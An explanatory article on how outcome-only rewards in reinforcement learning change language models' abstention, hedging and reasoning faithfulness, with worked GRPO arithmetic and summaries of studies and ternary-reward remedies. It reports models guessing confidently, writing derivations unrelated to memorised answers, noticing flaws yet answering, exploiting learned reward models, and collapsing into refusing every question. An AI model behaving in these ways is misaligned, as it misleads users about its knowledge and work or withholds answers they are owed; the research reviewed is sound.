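# How rewarding only correct final answers changes a language model's honesty, reasoning and questions

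## What an outcome-only reward grades and what it ignores

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known solution or code that must pass tests. The model writes an attempt, the program checks it, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Since the end of 2024, developers have used RLVR to build reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, sometimes thousands of words long, before their final answer. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models trained successfully with it.

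In the simplest version of the method, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This outcome-only reward leaves nearly everything the model writes ungraded, including its reasoning, its descriptions of what it did, its expressions of doubt, its admissions of ignorance and its requests for missing facts. Readers need these to decide whether to believe the model. Training can still change all of them, because each update acts on the whole response.

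### From a prompt to an update

Lambert's textbook uses the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The model lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time and puts its final answer, 77, in a box. The box is a typesetting convention that lets a program find the answer with a short search pattern, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", as Lambert writes. The program then compares this answer with the stored one and gives a score of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Code is usually checked with a set of tests and scores 1 if it passes them all, though some developers give partial credit.

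Developers choose such a narrow score deliberately, because it is harder to exploit. *Euston* (2026), a paper on training models out of mathematical sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim), uses a program that extracts a final True or False and awards 1.0 if it matches the correct label and 0.0 otherwise, without consulting another model. This loses some nuance, but the model in training cannot raise its score with prose that flatters a judge. DeepSeek gave a similar reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning models. Its researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. They rewarded an early model, R1-Zero, for correctness and, with equal weight, for format, which depended only on whether the reasoning sat between the right tags. With this narrow reward, its accuracy on AIME, an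 American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A score of 1 or 0 means little without something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets the comparison by having the model answer the same prompt several times, 16 times in the case of R1-Zero. In the mean-centred form of GRPO, the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ responses is

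$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is that response's reward. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model answers the prime-number prompt eight times and reaches 77 twice. The group average is 0.25, so the two correct responses get +0.75 each and the six others get −0.25. The standard version of GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43, which stretches the advantages to roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Lambert points out that this division gives extra weight to prompts that nearly every response gets right or nearly every response gets wrong.

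If all eight responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. This also excludes the questions the model can't answer, where "I don't know" would have been the right reply.

The grading program checks only the final answer, but the update affects the whole response. When the reward depends on the outcome alone, *DeepSeekMath* assigns a response's advantage to every token in it (a token is a word or a fragment of one). If the response is correct, the update reinforces its false starts, asides and expressions of doubt along with the final answer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says outcome rewards are easy to compute, but lists among their weaknesses that they carry no information about which step led to success or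 failure.

An explicit penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model helps preserve habits that the reward ignores, but this penalty has become weak, so little holds those habits in place. *DeepSeekMath* gave it a weight of 0.04, while R1-Zero and *Euston* both used 0.001, and Lambert lists several later reasoning models whose developers dropped it.

### Where honest conduct meets the reward

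Some honest replies score zero. Suppose that in one of the six failures above the model says "I don't know", and in another it asks the user whether 1 counts as a prime. Neither response contains a boxed 77, so each gets an advantage of −0.25, the same as a confident answer of 79, while a guess has some chance of scoring 1. When every response in the group fails, they all have an advantage of zero, so training pushes directly against "I don't know" only on prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

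No part of the score measures hedges or the chain of thought. Training reinforces a phrase like "this may be wrong" if the responses that contain it are right more often than the others in their group, and suppresses it if they are right less often. Hedging would decline if models hedge more when they are about to be wrong. They may well do so, but the arithmetic alone doesn't determine whether they do. Similarly, reasoning that contributes nothing still receives +0.75, even if the model would have written 77 without it.

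An outcome-only reward also gives sound and unsound work the same score when the final answer is correct. A response that counts 1 and 9 as primes and omits 3 and 7 still reaches the correct total of 77, so it scores 1. A lucky guess also scores 1, as does an answer that the model memorised in an earlier stage of training and then followed with a derivation it never used. A process reward, which grades the steps too, could in principle separate these cases.

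### Why calibration is a different question

Overconfidence is a mismatch between the confidence a model states and how often it is right. This is a separate problem from whether the model abstains, hedges, asks questions, reasons faithfully and reports truthfully. A model that answers 100 problems, states 80% confidence in each answer and gets 80 right is perfectly calibrated on that set. If it copied one of those answers from the name of an attached file and then wrote that it had derived the result from the equations, its account would be false, but its calibration score would be the same. A model that never abstains can also be well calibrated if it states 5% confidence in its wild guesses and is right 5% of the time.

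A model can be better calibrated than another yet decline to answer far less often, so measuring calibration alone can miss a drop in abstention. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, on factual questions. V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while R1 left 81. On the questions both attempted, R1 had the lower expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, at 0.317 against 0.496 for V3.

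### What counts as evidence

The same comparison can't show whether an outcome-only reward caused either change. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company built R1 from the base version of V3 in several stages. It first gave the model supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, on thousands of samples of conversational reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language, followed by another supervised round that included material unrelated to reasoning. The final stage of reinforcement learning combined correctness checks with learned models of helpfulness and harmlessness. Any of these stages could have changed how often the model declines to answer. Newer releases are even harder to interpret. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train a set of specialist models and then merge their skills into one final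 model, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

Showing that a reward changes a model requires measuring the same model before and after training with that reward. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They took small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models that could already follow instructions but had had no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and trained them on puzzles and problems whose answers a program can score. After training, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's final answer depended less on its written reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. The training caused this change, since nothing else happened to the model between the two measurements. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that standard reinforcement finetuning,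 another name for RLVR, could cut a model's refusal rate by more than 80% on mathematics problems that have no answer.

Even this design doesn't show which part of the training run caused the change. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, warn that the choice of algorithm, the training data and the sampling settings all confound the effect of a reward. For example, if every training problem has an answer, a model may stop refusing because it never meets a case that calls for refusal. A second run that differs in only one respect can test this. Shi and colleagues made unanswerable problems 10% of the training data, and appropriate refusals largely came back with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. This suggests that the mix of problems explains much of the loss of refusals, alongside the scoring rule.

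### The "RLVR tax"

In a position paper, Tu and colleagues use the term "RLVR tax" for the unintended effects that accompany gains in accuracy. In their account, models abstain less, their confidence tracks their accuracy less well, and they follow instructions less reliably over long outputs. Their long visible reasoning also gives attackers more to exploit and leaks more private information. The paper's evidence is mixed, since it also cites a study in which RLVR improved how well models followed precise instructions, and reports that R1 was better calibrated than V3. Tu and colleagues also use "RLVR" for any training on automatically checkable signals, which can include a reward for well-judged refusal, so some of what they discuss is not outcome-only.

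They describe the tax as "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR". Their measurements are good evidence that it isn't unique to RLVR. They compared three versions of Qwen2.5 at each of two sizes on the same kind of factual questions: the ordinary instruction-tuned model, a distilled model trained to imitate R1's outputs, and a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model, from Tu and colleagues | Questions without an answer | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
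|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, instruction-tuned | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B, distilled from R1 | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| 32B, instruction-tuned | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B, distilled from R1 | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |

The distilled models had already almost stopped abstaining, and the reinforcement-learning versions barely differ from them. Accuracy on the questions that all versions attempted did not rise, so the extra answers do not reflect extra knowledge. Reinforcement learning may still be responsible, because the distilled models learned from R1, which had been through a great deal of it, and they may have copied a habit that RLVR produced in R1. The abstention count also includes every response from which the researchers could extract no answer, so it combines an honest "I don't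 know" with a reply that ran out of space. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that different extraction rules would change the rates. Their table marks fewer abstentions as the better result, although the paper treats their loss as a drawback.

Tu and colleagues also criticize how researchers measure the benefits. Reports often allow the trained model many attempts per problem and the baseline only one or a few, so part of the gain comes from extra search. When they re-ran published models under matched conditions, one small model's AIME 2024 score fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, though several other models' scores hardly changed and a few rose. Attempt inflation also distorts scores, because a model that stops declining questions will get some extra answers right even if it has learned nothing new. Calibration can also worsen while accuracy rises, and an accuracy figure alone would not show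 this.

Another problem is contamination, where test problems have leaked into the training data. When shown only the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached the right answer on 58% of MATH-500, an older test set, but on none of the problems from AIME 2025. Tu and colleagues raise this as a reason to distrust claims about reasoning ability. It also matters for honesty, because a model that has memorized an answer can write a derivation that played no part in producing it, and an outcome-only reward will reinforce both the answer and the derivation.

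They propose a minimum reporting standard that includes matched numbers of attempts, at least three repeated runs, a contamination check, and a stress test wherever a language model acts as judge. For questions of honesty, the most useful requirement is to publish abstention rates next to accuracy on the questions both models attempted. They did not test alternative rewards, which would have required more training runs, so support for the claim that the tax is avoidable has to come from experiments like those of Yu and colleagues, who added terms for reasoning quality to the outcome reward. Their model matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR, and its answers depended more on the reasoning it wrote.

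## Why models stop saying "I don't know"

An outcome-only reward never makes "I don't know" the best reply to a question that has an answer. If an attempt is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$$

and an abstention earns 0. Guessing therefore pays whenever $p$ is above zero, however slightly. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking one at random has an expected reward of 0.001, and even that beats an admission of ignorance. If a wrong answer cost a point, guessing would pay only when $p$ was above one half. A score of 1 or 0 has no such threshold.

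### From the incentive to the update

A GRPO group like the one in the prime-number example might have two correct responses, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Each correct response then gets an advantage of +0.75, and the abstention gets −0.25, the same as each wrong response.

The "I don't know" gets the same advantage as each wrong answer, −0.25. But an unsure model can choose whether to attempt an answer but can't ensure that it is correct, so the comparison that matters is between abstaining and all the attempts together. The advantages of the seven attempts, two correct and five wrong, add up to 2 × 0.75 − 5 × 0.25 = +0.25. The update therefore favours attempting an answer, even though most of the attempts failed.

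More generally, if the model abstains in a fraction $a$ of its responses and its attempts succeed with probability $p$, the average advantage is $ap$ for an attempt and $-(1-a)p$ for an abstention. Both are proportional to $p$, so the pressure to answer is strongest on problems that the model usually solves when it tries, where abstaining was a mistake. A group of responses with no correct answer gives no training signal, so training never reinforces "I don't know" on the questions where it was the right reply. If a model stops abstaining on unanswerable questions, the habit of answering must have spread from the answerable ones, though we can't predict from these formulas how far it spreads.

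*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from the reasoning of a small Qwen3 model that the researchers trained with a binary reward and a prompt that gave no cue about guessing or caution. In one excerpt, the model tries several ideas on a geometry problem and ends, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1". The researchers chose the excerpts as illustrations, so these don't show how common such guesses are. The pattern is clearer in their experiment with Minesweeper, a game in which the player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by hitting a mine. A model rewarded only for clearing the whole board cleared 67.4% of the test puzzles and hit a mine in 17.0%. Its errors became much more frequent in the second half of the 12-turn game, when a reckless move might still win and the model would earn nothing for a safe move that left the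 board unfinished.

### The hallucination tax

Shi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether RLVR reduces refusals. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unanswerable. o3-mini could delete a key fact, make one vague, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never introduced, or remove the question. It could also leave a problem unchanged if every change would be too obvious.

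One of the original problems describes consecutive whole numbers, starting with 1, on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, the rest average 35 7/17, and the solver must find the erased number. Without the starting number, the problem has several solutions. The list could be 69 numbers starting at 1 with 7 erased, or 18 numbers starting at 27 with 37 erased. A model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and gave 37 as its final answer.

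Deciding whether an olympiad problem is unanswerable takes some expertise, so two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 themselves. They agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites sound, compared with 66.78% for GPT-4o, which they tried as an alternative. The training data therefore contains a fair number of flawed problems, but the researchers verified all 246 problems in the test set by hand.

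Every question, in training and testing, ended with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know, so the grading program could recognize refusals. Shi and colleagues trained two base models and two instruction-tuned ones, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average.

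After RLVR, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% after. None of the models refused often even before training, and RLVR removed most of the refusals they did make.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and retrained the models. Each cell in the table below gives the result of standard training, then the result with the 10% replacement. SelfAware contains factual questions with no answer, such as where all aliens are located, and AMC23 is a set of ordinary competition problems.

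| Model, from Shi and colleagues | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, own test set | Accuracy, AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 57% → 47% |

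Accuracy fell most on AMC23, by up to ten points. That benchmark has only 40 problems, so ten points is four problems, though the researchers averaged eight runs to reduce noise. On the four other answerable benchmarks, no model lost more than five points, and the three Qwen models lost nothing on MATH-500.

The smallest model's refusals stayed rare when unanswerable problems made up 10% of its training, but jumped to about 90% when they made up 30%. A likely reason is that a reward can reinforce "I don't know" only if the model sometimes writes it, and this one hardly ever did. A larger share of unanswerable problems gives it more chances to write that reply. The two instruction-tuned models often reached high refusal rates within the first 50 training steps, so they evidently needed to learn little. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on the answerable benchmarks more. With half the training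 problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%.

This repair keeps the outcome-only reward. The program still compares the final answer with a stored one, which for the altered problems is "I don't know". The harm therefore comes from combining a binary score with an answer key in which every question has a solution. But the repair leaves the original incentive in place on solvable problems. A model trained this way learns to refuse defective questions, which is different from admitting that a sound question is too hard for it. Shi and colleagues write that their models learned the boundaries of their own knowledge, and cite the gains on SelfAware. But nobody can answer those SelfAware questions, and the researchers did not report how often the same models refused ordinary factual questions, so some of the 99% may be indiscriminate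 refusal. Rewarding an honest admission on a solvable problem requires a third level of reward between right and wrong.

Gu, Li and colleagues found a similar effect with GRPO in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026). They trained two reasoning models on a mixture of complete problems and problems that lacked a fact needed for a unique answer. A model earned 1 point for abstaining on an incomplete problem and lost 1 for abstaining on a complete one. Abstention on incomplete problems rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and from 21.1% to 63.6% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their accuracy on complete problems fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can evidently raise or lower abstention, depending on what is rewarded.

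### Abstention across published models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 released models for the same loss, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some of the questions have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. Others rest on a false premise, ask about events after the model's training, or leave out essential information. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

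The researchers define abstention broadly, as any response that expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. A small language model classified the responses, and it agreed with the researchers' own labels on 88% of a hand-labelled sample. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained. Recall hardly improved with size among Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters.

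Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training concentrates on. Since each pair shares an architecture and pretraining, the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning fine-tuning fairly well, but not the effect of the reward. One of the two is a Llama model distilled from R1. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the models whose reasoning training was purely supervised. The other, s1.1, also learned by imitating worked examples. The 24% drop is therefore evidence about copying the output of reasoning models, much like the results for the distilled Qwen models in the comparison by Tu and colleagues.

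A second experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues tests the effect of the reward more directly, by measuring abstention before and after RLVR. It uses Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training: supervised examples, then optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally RLVR. Abstention improved over the first two stages in most scenarios and then dropped after RLVR, with consistent results in a larger version of the model. The experiment can't separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the problems used in the RLVR stage, which were mathematics and instruction-following tasks with checkable outcomes. On questions with missing context, abstention had already fallen sharply in the supervised stage, perhaps because the examples included few such questions.

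Reasoning length can also affect abstention, even without further training. The researchers cut off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and made it answer. With more tokens it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete problems and got worse on UMWP. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test. A system prompt describing when to abstain raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, so a model that rarely abstains by default still has at least some ability to do so.

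More recent models show the same gap. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini. The models were told that the task might lack information and that they should abstain if it did. Even so, every reasoning model was worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at solving answerable ones. The pattern was the reverse across the instruction-tuned versions.

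All of the reasoning models also did worse than people. The human comparison included 83 participants after exclusions, who answered questions from a pool of 24. Their task was easier in one respect, because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to raise the objection unprompted in free text. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of model to reasoning fine-tuning. Their comparison is consistent with that, but the term covers quite different training methods, and at least one of the reasoning models was distilled from R1.

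### Noticing the flaw and answering anyway

A model might answer an unanswerable question because it missed the flaw, or because it noticed the flaw and answered anyway. To tell these apart, Gu and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning and judge whether it recognized that information was missing. Before the extra training, the model distilled from R1 recognized this in 45.3% of the incomplete questions but abstained in only 18.6%. For the Qwen3 model, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%. When these models noticed the gap, they still answered about three times in five. Missing the flaw was still more common than noticing it and answering anyway. The R1 distillation missed it in about 55% of cases, and noticed it but answered anyway in about 27%.

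Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their chain of thought.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined the models' internals as well as their text. They gave five reasoning models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families the altered problems from Shi and colleagues, with a prompt that forbade extra assumptions and allowed "I don't know". In their main comparison, abstention ranged from 16.9% for an 8-billion-parameter distillation of R1 to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. When the models failed, they either invented the missing detail, such as a handling charge that the problem never mentioned, and calculated an answer from it, or repeated the same reasoning until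 they ran out of tokens. The repetitive responses sometimes included a statement that the problem lacked information.

The researchers then interrupted the reasoning in these failures and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model kept repeating itself, it replied "I don't know" to at least one interruption. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. By the end of the reasoning, most probes were right more than 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

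These results suggest that the models often detect a sign that a question is unanswerable, but one too weak to stop them answering. "Knowingly" is too strong a word for this. Repeated interruptions give a model repeated chances to say "I don't know", and the follow-up request to explain why the question was unanswerable revealed that it was. A probe shows that the activations contain some information about answerability, but not that the model uses it, and the altered problems may differ from the originals in other detectable ways. Liu and colleagues also found that, at the interruptions, the models gave "I don't know" a lower probability in the failures than in the cases that ended in a correct abstention.

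Outcome-only reward could produce this separation between a model's doubts and its final answer, although none of these experiments measured it before and after RLVR. When every training problem is solvable, a response gets a positive advantage if the model doubts that the problem can be solved but then solves it, and a negative one if the model stops at the doubt. This training would preserve the doubts but stop them from affecting the final answer. The GRPO experiment by Gu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. Once correct abstention earned a reward, the R1 distillation abstained in 81.4% of the cases where it had noticed missing information, up from 41.1%. This result doesn't show whether such a model could learn to ask for the missing fact instead of just declining.

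### Whether a complete training pipeline helps

Some evidence suggests that reasoning training can make models more reliable about facts. Yao and colleagues grouped reasoning models by training method and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of short factual questions. All four models that had supervised training on long reasoning followed by RLVR were more accurate than their counterparts. R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, while its counterpart V3 scored 23.8%. Three models that had reinforcement learning without the supervised stage mostly lost accuracy, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA. Models with supervised training alone also did worse on average. The researchers concluded that supervised training followed by RLVR tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it.

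However, they measured accuracy, which counts "I don't know" and a false answer as equally wrong, just as the reward does. Tu and colleagues found that R1 leaves far fewer factual questions unanswered than V3, so some of its advantage may come from lucky guesses, and it may also give more false answers. The losses in the other group are no clearer evidence of a change in willingness to guess. Yao and colleagues link them to reasoning that repeats the same flawed idea and to final answers that don't match the reasoning. One of the four favourable comparisons doesn't involve a difference in training, since it compares Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on and off.

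Other tests of the complete pipeline had the opposite result. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) compared the same two DeepSeek models on three other benchmarks and found that R1 hallucinated more than V3. At least one of those benchmarks requires the model to judge which answer is factually correct. Both findings may be right, because a model could recall more facts than its predecessor but be worse at rejecting falsehoods. Among models that take images as input, *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) found that the original model did best on four perception benchmarks, followed by the model trained with reinforcement learning alone and then the one trained with the complete pipeline. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, still treats the matter as disputed. To settle it for abstention, researchers would have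 to count refusals and false answers separately, before and after each stage.

### Abstention in current models

The models in AbstentionBench date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores are a poor guide to the present. A more current source is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It defines the hallucination rate as

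$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

so the rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly. At the launch, recorded in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

Models now differ widely on this measure. In June, a personal blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), quoted the company's figures as 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. The October revision, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), lists the lowest rates as 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so the June and October figures aren't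 strictly comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain a range this wide. A capable model clearly doesn't have to guess nearly every time it doesn't know the answer. The scores don't show which rewards or training data made the difference.

Higher accuracy doesn't bring more abstention either. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, so 0 means equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on only about 5% of the questions.

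AA-Omniscience tests whether a model admits that it doesn't know a fact, but a model could do this well and still miss a flaw in the question. In May 2026, Gu and colleagues tested a group of open and closed models and found that the highest abstention rate on incomplete questions was 41.4%, although the same models solved most of the complete ones. The models they tested predate Gemini 4 and Fable 5.1.

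## Paying models to admit ignorance

Mixing unanswerable problems into the training data brings refusals back, but it gives a model no reason to admit that an ordinary question is too hard for it. A ternary reward does. It usually pays +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If an attempt is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

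which is above zero only when $p$ is above 0.5. A model that maximizes this reward answers when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and otherwise says "I don't know".

One half is an arbitrary place to draw the line, and few people would accept it for a drug dose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, replace it with a confidence target $t$. A wrong answer then costs $t/(1-t)$ points, and the expected reward of an attempt becomes

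$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

so answering pays only when $p$ is above $t$. A target of 0.5 gives the ternary reward, with a penalty of 1. A target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9, and a target of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, which belongs to a target of two-thirds). With a target of 0 the penalty disappears and guessing always pays.

Kalai and colleagues designed this rule for benchmarks, and they want each question to state the target and the penalty so that a model can adjust to them. If the penalty were hidden, developers would have to agree on a single one, and a model tuned to it would do badly under any other. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may score it below an answer that contains errors. In a later journal paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*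 (2026), they argue that headline accuracy figures reward unwarranted guessing. A model trained to abstain is therefore likely to lose places on most leaderboards.

### What the ternary reward reinforces

The earlier group of eight responses had two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the ternary reward, the scores add up to −3, so the group average is −0.375. Subtracting that average from each score gives the advantages in the table. The table also covers a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, whose average is −0.75.

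| Group and reward | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention: binary | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 correct, 5 wrong, 1 abstention: ternary | +1.375 | −0.625 | +0.375 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions: binary | – | 0 | 0 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstentions: ternary | – | −0.25 | +0.75 |

The two rewards differ most when no response in a group is correct. The model learns nothing from such a group under the binary reward, but under the ternary reward it learns to abstain, as long as at least one of the responses abstained.

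The advantage of an abstention is the number of wrong answers minus the number of correct ones, divided by the group size, so it is positive whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the abstentions in the hopeless group an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct answer gets in a group with two correct and six wrong answers. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, this division cancels out the size of the gap between the two scores, so an abstention gets the same advantage whether it scores slightly higher than a wrong answer or far higher.

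### TruthRL

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and the ternary reward. The training questions came from CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and another language model judged the responses. The paper compared the trained models with the original models, with models trained the same way with a binary reward, and with several other methods. One of these, R-Tuning, samples 256 answers to each training question and, if none is right, trains the model to imitate "I don't know".

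The main measure, truthfulness, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On CRAG with retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model answered 48.8% of the questions correctly and 43.5% wrongly, and so scored 5.3. R-Tuning left accuracy almost unchanged but cut wrong answers to 33.1%, and scored 15.2. Training with a binary reward raised accuracy to 60.3%, but the model almost never abstained, so it answered 39.5% wrongly and scored 20.8. With the ternary reward, it answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% wrongly, and scored 37.2.

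The next table averages the results over CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, then the share of wrong ones.

| Model and setting, from Wei and colleagues | Untrained | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% / 54.1% | 52.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 18.8% |
| Llama, without documents | 32.1% / 53.1% | 36.7% / 63.3% | 31.0% / 20.5% |
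| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% / 46.5% | 47.9% / 50.1% | 37.6% / 14.6% |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7% / 61.4% | 28.6% / 70.6% | 18.6% / 12.9% |

Truthfulness is the average ternary reward, so it favours the model trained on that reward. But the separate figures for accuracy and wrong answers also support ternary training. Compared with binary training, it lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points but removed at least three wrong answers for every correct one lost. Compared with the untrained model, accuracy rose in one of the four rows and fell by at most 4 points in the others.

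The ternary model also abstained mostly where it should. On a subset of CRAG questions that hardly any method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ternary model abstained on only 2.7%, and its accuracy was slightly higher than before training.

Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, a model that maximizes its expected reward should answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. As expected, the model abstained more often as the reward rose, on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of CRAG questions. Its accuracy was 57.7%, 56.6% and 50.5%.

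In one run, a rule-based checker replaced the judge, and the model abstained on nearly every question. It answered 3.6% of the questions wrong and essentially none right. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the checker's cruder feedback. The checker probably rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which made attempting an answer seem less rewarding than abstaining.

### Collapse into always abstaining

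Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found that the ternary reward can cause this failure even with a capable judge. They trained the same Llama model on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Abstention fell to zero early on under a binary reward, and accuracy then climbed, whereas under the ternary reward abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response then scored 0, so training could not get the model to answer again. Larger batches reduced the early drop in accuracy.

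To find the cause, they sorted the groups of responses by the kinds of responses in each. Of the groups that can teach a model about abstention, the most common contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining is the right thing to learn for those questions at that point in training, but the model also starts to abstain on questions that it can answer, or could have learned to answer with more training.

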